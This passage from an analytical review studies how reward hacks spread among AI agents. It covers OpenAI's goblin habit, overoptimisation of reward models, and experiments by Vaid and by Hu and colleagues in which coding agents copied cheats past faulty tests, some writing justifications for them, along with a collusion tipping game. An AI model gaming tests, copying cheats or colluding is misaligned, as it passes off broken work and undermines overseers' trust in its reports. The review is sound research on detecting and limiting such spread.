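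Responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers containing those words higher.

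OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins also rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, the model then mentions them more often, and developers use some of its answers as examples in later training. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also revealed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

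OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

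The rise in GPT-5.5 is good evidence that a habit can outlast the setting where it was first rewarded, but weaker evidence about how the habit reached that model. The reused answers probably contributed, but the reward had already spread goblins beyond the Nerdy setting within a single model, and OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the reused answers. It also doesn't report retraining the reward signal on goblin-filled answers. The case therefore documents outputs shaping later models, but the evaluator may have scored goblins the same way throughout.

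The habit's spread also helped end it. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be charming, and it began to investigate only after users complained that the model was oddly familiar and a safety researcher had run into several goblins. This outside check worked because goblins are easy to notice and count. A habit of sounding slightly too confident could spread the same way and might take much longer to notice.

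### Retraining a reward model between rounds

Many developers train language models with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. If the reward model stays fixed, its scores nearly always rise during training, but the answers' true quality often rises at first and then falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this problem, called overoptimisation, and the usual way to study it. Researchers use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, train a smaller one on its preferences, and measure how far the two models' scores diverge.

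One remedy is to collect new preferences on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this in simulations with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the retrained reward models came closer to the gold one, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting from the original language model each round was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far the model could improve.

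In the simulation, the gold model is a perfect outside check because its preferences are correct by definition. Human raters, however, can share a blind spot with the reward model. Suppose 50 of the new comparisons pit a padded, confident answer against a plain, correct one. If raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time, the reward model gets 40 examples against padding and 10 in favour. If padding fools them 60% of the time, it gets 30 in favour and 20 against. Collecting more comparisons would then strengthen the reward model's preference for padding, so the exploit would earn more reward as more agents used it.

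In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often make shared blind spots permanent instead of removing them. The simulation doesn't contradict this, since its gold model could not be fooled.

Even perfect raters have trouble detecting an exploit that every agent uses, because they only compare the agents' answers with one another. If a share x of answers contain the exploit, the probability that exactly one answer in a random pair contains it is 2x(1 − x). Out of 1,000 pairs, that is about 20 when x is 1%, 500 at 50%, 20 at 99%, and none at 100%. The exploit becomes easier to detect as it spreads to half the answers, and harder after that. A developer could avoid this by including answers from an older model in the comparisons.

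Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge, and Wang and colleagues argue that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots and language biases. One such bias might be a preference for AI-written text. Suppose a judge gives AI-written answers an extra 0.1 regardless of quality. That bonus stays the same however many users submit them. But if the developer retrains the judge on the answers it has approved, the bonus might grow to 0.1 + 0.3x, where x is the share of users submitting AI-written answers. Having an AI write the answers would then raise the reward even for the first user, and raise it more with each new one.

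Researchers could measure an evaluator's preference for AI-written answers by having it compare them with human-written answers of equal quality. To test whether the preference reinforces itself, they would need to make the same comparison before and after several rounds of retraining, with different shares of AI-written text in the training data.

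## How exploits pass from agent to agent

Developers often let AI agents read one another's work so that they can build on it. An exploit can then spread because more agents see it, even if its premium D(x) is the same whatever share x of agents use it. In the replicator equation, exposure enters through the factor x and payoff through D(x), so a growing number of users is not evidence of a growing premium. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to hold either payoff or exposure fixed.

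### Copying when the payoff is constant

In 17 experiments published in November 2026, Vaid fixed the payoff and varied what the agents could see. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with a few visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could be honest by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, but it could pass only by breaking the rule.

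In most experiments, the system labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. If acceptance is the reward, cheating earns 1 and honest work earns 0 no matter how many other agents cheat. The exploit is therefore neutral, like other exploits of a fixed automated check.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' latest code. Of those who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment set the number of accepted cheats in the record:

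| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For each model, the first cheat made far more difference than the next two together. The reward for passing never changed, though a developer who saw only these percentages could naturally explain them by a premium that rose with x. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model tested that never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

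A teammate's cheat may spread because it shows a method that works, or because its label suggests that nobody minds. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Although they had no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and weren't told this. The statement also explains how cheating began in the teams, where a third of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything.

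### Rejected cheats and warnings

Agents do not seem to copy cheats only for the reward, because they also copy cheats that earned nothing. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it much more often when it was labelled "accepted", but most also copied it when it was labelled "rejected". Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

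In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and chose the label itself. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed visible in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat there (34%) cheated as well. A real reviewer seems to have discouraged more agents than a planted label did, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

Warnings worked better if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one honest agent had named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, and 2 did after two such warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of warned agents still cheated, compared with 20% of those who received the same warning about an unlabelled cheat. The location of the warning also mattered, since an honest agent's note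 in the record, next to its own code, made almost no difference.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was only 12%.

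Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. If agents were linked at random and these rates held, the cheating share would level off at just under 40%, because by then most agents who could see a cheat would already have seen one. Contagion can therefore make cheating spread and then level off even if the premium stays constant.

On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although the design was the same, so contagion must depend heavily on the task or on how easily an agent can adapt the cheat it sees. In another of the experiments, which had no networks, cheating carried over somewhat from one problem to the next. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record both times. The difference nearly disappeared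 when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

These experiments kept the models' weights fixed, so they show that agents imitate each other within a conversation or a team, but not whether training on the accepted cheats would make the habit permanent.

### Why hacks fade on easy tasks and can grow on hard ones

Honest work could never pass in Vaid's problems. When it can pass, an honest solution can take the place of a hack among the examples that the next agent sees. Hu and colleagues studied this with chains of coding agents. They first trained small open models against a faulty checker until the models learned to hack it. The next agent in the chain, which had no such training, saw some of their passing programs and then wrote its own for a different task. Its passing programs went to the agent after it, and so on for six steps. The researchers used a stricter test,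 which was not used in the chain, to identify the hacks among the passing programs.

Suppose a small share x of the passing programs are hacks, and each agent sees k of them. The chance that one of the k is a hack is about kx. Let θ₁ be the probability that an agent produces a hack after seeing exactly one, and u₀ the probability that it passes without a hack after seeing none. About kxθ₁ of all attempts are then hacks and about u₀ are other passes, so the share of hacks among the next agent's passing programs is about kθ₁/u₀ times x. Hu and colleagues call this multiplier the propagation factor:

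R = kθ₁/u₀.

Rare hacks become more common if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.15, R is 2.5 on hard tasks (u₀ = 0.3) and 0.83 on easy tasks (u₀ = 0.9). Hacks that start at 1% of passing programs rise to 2.5% after one step and about 6% after two on the hard tasks, but fall to 0.83% and then about 0.7% on the easy ones. The agents are equally willing to copy in both cases, but they produce three times as many honest programs on the easy tasks, so hacks make up a shrinking share of the programs that pass.

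The experiments followed this pattern. Over the full set of tasks, honest programs generally diluted the hacks. On tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of hack became much more common. The estimate of R for that model was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked program contained comments justifying the hack, and below 1 when it didn't.

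Hu and colleagues also tested dilution by adding correct programs to the pool from which the next agent's examples came. They estimated that R would fall to 1 if the added programs made up 53% of the candidates. Hacks grew when they added none, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. They ran only three chains at each level, but they based the prediction on separate measurements of θ₁ and u₀, so the agreement is fairly convincing. In the worked example with R = 2.5, R would fall to 1 if added correct programs made up about 31% of the candidates.

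R predicts whether a hack spreads only while the hack is rare, so a hack with R below 1 can still spread if it starts out common. Suppose each agent sees two passing programs. It hacks 20% of the time if one is a hack and always if both are. Otherwise it works honestly and passes half the time. Then R = 2 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.8, so rare hacks die out. But if more than a third of passing programs are hacks, agents see two hacks together often enough for hacking to take over. This tipping share comes entirely from how strongly the examples influence agents, because a hack's reward doesn't change.

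Hacks can also change as they pass along a chain. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, later agents wrote more justifications for the hack, and more persuasive ones. When the sixth agent's programs served as examples for another model, Qwen3-235B, that model hacked 67% of the time, compared with 12% when the examples came from the small model that had started the chain. Nobody trained the agents to make the hack spread more easily. Perhaps agents were more likely to copy programs with a plausible excuse, so those programs made up more of what the next agent saw.

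Exposure and payoff can also reinforce each other. In a further test, a coordinating model assigned each task to one of four coding agents after looking at their past work and pass rates. Several coordinating models chose the hacking agent more often than they chose the same model without the hacking training. Giving the hacking agent more work would also put more hacked code where other agents can read it.

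### What code review costs

A reviewer who checks programs before they reach the next agent can reduce R. If the reviewer accepts a fraction a_H of hacks and a fraction a_N of other passing programs, the propagation factor becomes

R × a_H/a_N.

With R = 2.5, a reviewer who accepts 30% of hacks and 90% of honest work lowers R to 0.83. If the reviewer accepts only 60% of honest work, R is 1.25 and hacks still spread. Rejecting honest work wastes it and removes examples that would have diluted the hacks.

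Hu and colleagues found that AI reviewers blocked most hacks. Several let through almost none, but even those rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers were more likely to accept a hack when told that the program had passed the automated tests. Every model tested as a programmer hacked less when asked to check its own code, though most still produced some hacks.

The formula for R assumes that a rejected program disappears. It implies that a reviewer as accurate as the one in Vaid's experiment should stop almost any exploit from spreading, but the rejected cheats in that experiment stayed in the record. Removing rejected work from shared records might therefore be as important as detecting cheats, but Vaid leaves that to future research.

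### Why the two studies rank Claude and GPT models differently

In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied cheats readily and Claude didn't copy any. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse for some models. The table shows how often each model hacked after seeing ten passing programs from one of the agents Hu's team had trained to hack. The last column covers only tasks where the model's first program failed. The model could then see the error and try again up to eight times.

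| Model | Hacked on the first try | Hacked later, if the first try failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

The Claude models in this table differ greatly from one another, and Vaid tested only Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any of them. Vaid's instructions also explicitly forbade the cheat and offered a way to report the problem, while the programmers in the chains received no such rule. Hu and colleagues add that a model may copy few hacks because it fails to recognise or reproduce them, not because it is unwilling. That explanation is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time.

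GPT-5.5's results depended heavily on the test procedure. It almost never hacked on its first attempt, but it hacked in about a quarter of the cases where it failed first and kept trying. Neither study supports a general ranking of the two companies' models.

### When the payoff depends on how many join

In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025), both payoff and exposure depended on the number of participants. Eight copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, each chose whether to join in what the researchers call collusion. In one version of the game, if at least four agents joined, collusion succeeded and the capital of all eight grew by 20%, whether or not they had joined. Otherwise, the agents that had joined lost 20% and the rest kept what they had. After each round, all eight saw who had joined and what had happened.

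The premium for joining is therefore −0.2 when fewer than four join and zero when four or more do. An agent gains by joining only if exactly three others join, because it then brings the total to four. This isn't quite a self-reinforcing exploit, since the premium never becomes positive, but a group can still tip from failure to success.

Some of the models were trained before the game in ways that discouraged joining. When the threshold was four agents, 76.8% of agents without this training joined at first, compared with 57.1% after one kind of training and 35.7% after GRPO. These rates equal 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 choices, so each probably comes from just seven groups of eight. Over three rounds, collusion became more common when the threshold was two or four agents, but became rarer and often nearly disappeared when it was six or eight.

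Training against collusion made the first success less likely but didn't rule it out. If each agent joins independently with a probability of 35.7%, fewer than three join on average, but about 31% of groups would still reach four by chance. In one GRPO-trained group, five agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Some of them wrote that they had changed their minds because of the earlier result.

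The size of the reward mattered less than whether the agents expected to succeed. With a threshold of six, collusion grew among the untrained agents only when success brought an 80% gain. Han and colleagues present the results as a loss of alignment, in which the agents abandon what their training taught them. But the example instructions describe investing in a shared pool that benefits everyone, which isn't obviously wrong, so the experiment is better evidence about how groups cross a threshold than about cheating.

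Chance should matter less in larger groups. *Indirect tipping* (2026) studied populations of language models that had agreed on a convention, and measured what share of the population a committed minority needed to replace it with another. The outcome became more predictable as the population grew, and the required share approached the value calculated for a very large population. A thousand independent agents would therefore rarely reach such a share by chance, but copies of the same model may not be independent.

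### Copies that switch together

The exploit with D = −2 + 10x pays only if more than 20% of agents use it. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of trying it on a given day. If they decide independently, about 50 will try it, and the chance of 200 or more is negligible. If all 1,000 are copies of one model and react to each day's task in the same way, then all of them try it at once on 5% of days. The average share is 5% in both cases, but the copies exceed the 20% tipping share on the days they try it. Even if only 300 of the agents were copies, they could raise the share above 20% by all trying it on the same day.

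An exploit can spread without any agent seeing another. Vaid's sentence about acceptance came close to triggering this kind of spread, since it raised cheating from 6% to 44% among agents that had nothing to copy. A developer who put the same sentence into every agent's instructions could cause a similar jump in all of them.

Real copies don't always act alike, because models choose their words partly at random. If N agents each try the exploit with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the share that tries it has a standard deviation of

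√(p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]).

With p = 0.05 and 1,000 independent agents, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so a share of 20% is more than 20 standard deviations from the average. With ρ = 0.68, the standard deviation is about 18 points, and 20% is less than one standard deviation from the average. Adding agents then barely reduces the standard deviation, because only the second term shrinks as N grows.

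The figure of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often models get the same questions wrong. It is the average correlation between copies of the same model, across four small models. Between different models, the average was 0.40, which would still give a standard deviation of about 14 points. By the paper's formula, N agents with correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.70, ten copies and a thousand copies are both equivalent to about 1.4. In the paper's simulated betting market, going from 5 copies to 40 didn't improve accuracy.

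Training models to give the answers people prefer seems to be partly responsible for the correlation between their errors. In one model family, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the version with 70 billion. Begin and colleagues used questions built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors look more alike than usual. It is also a guess that choices to use an exploit would be as correlated as wrong answers to a quiz, since no one appears to have measured that.

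Using models from several companies should help, but only to a limited extent, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistake. A shared error could therefore lead many agents to the same exploit and also keep the judge from detecting it.

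In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models answered correctly.

Part of this agreement arises because some questions have one especially plausible wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for that by comparing each pair's answers with those of 36 other models to the same questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing patterns scored 0.167 and the least similar pairs 0.086. Agreement beyond chance is smaller than the raw percentages suggest, but even the least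 similar pairs show some. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that any such figure depends on what researchers count as chance and on which models and questions they choose.

Copies can also coordinate deliberately without exchanging messages. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to do open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of the same language model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. If an exploit earns a reward only when many agents choose it, copies may find it much more easily than people would.

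The same similarity causes trouble when agents do better by acting differently. If all the agents are copies and take the self-correcting exploit D = 4 − 10x at once, each earns 6 less than it would from honest work, and they may then all abandon it together. When the reward was for giving different answers, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies differed more often if they first listed many valid answers and then picked one at random, though they still matched more often than people did.
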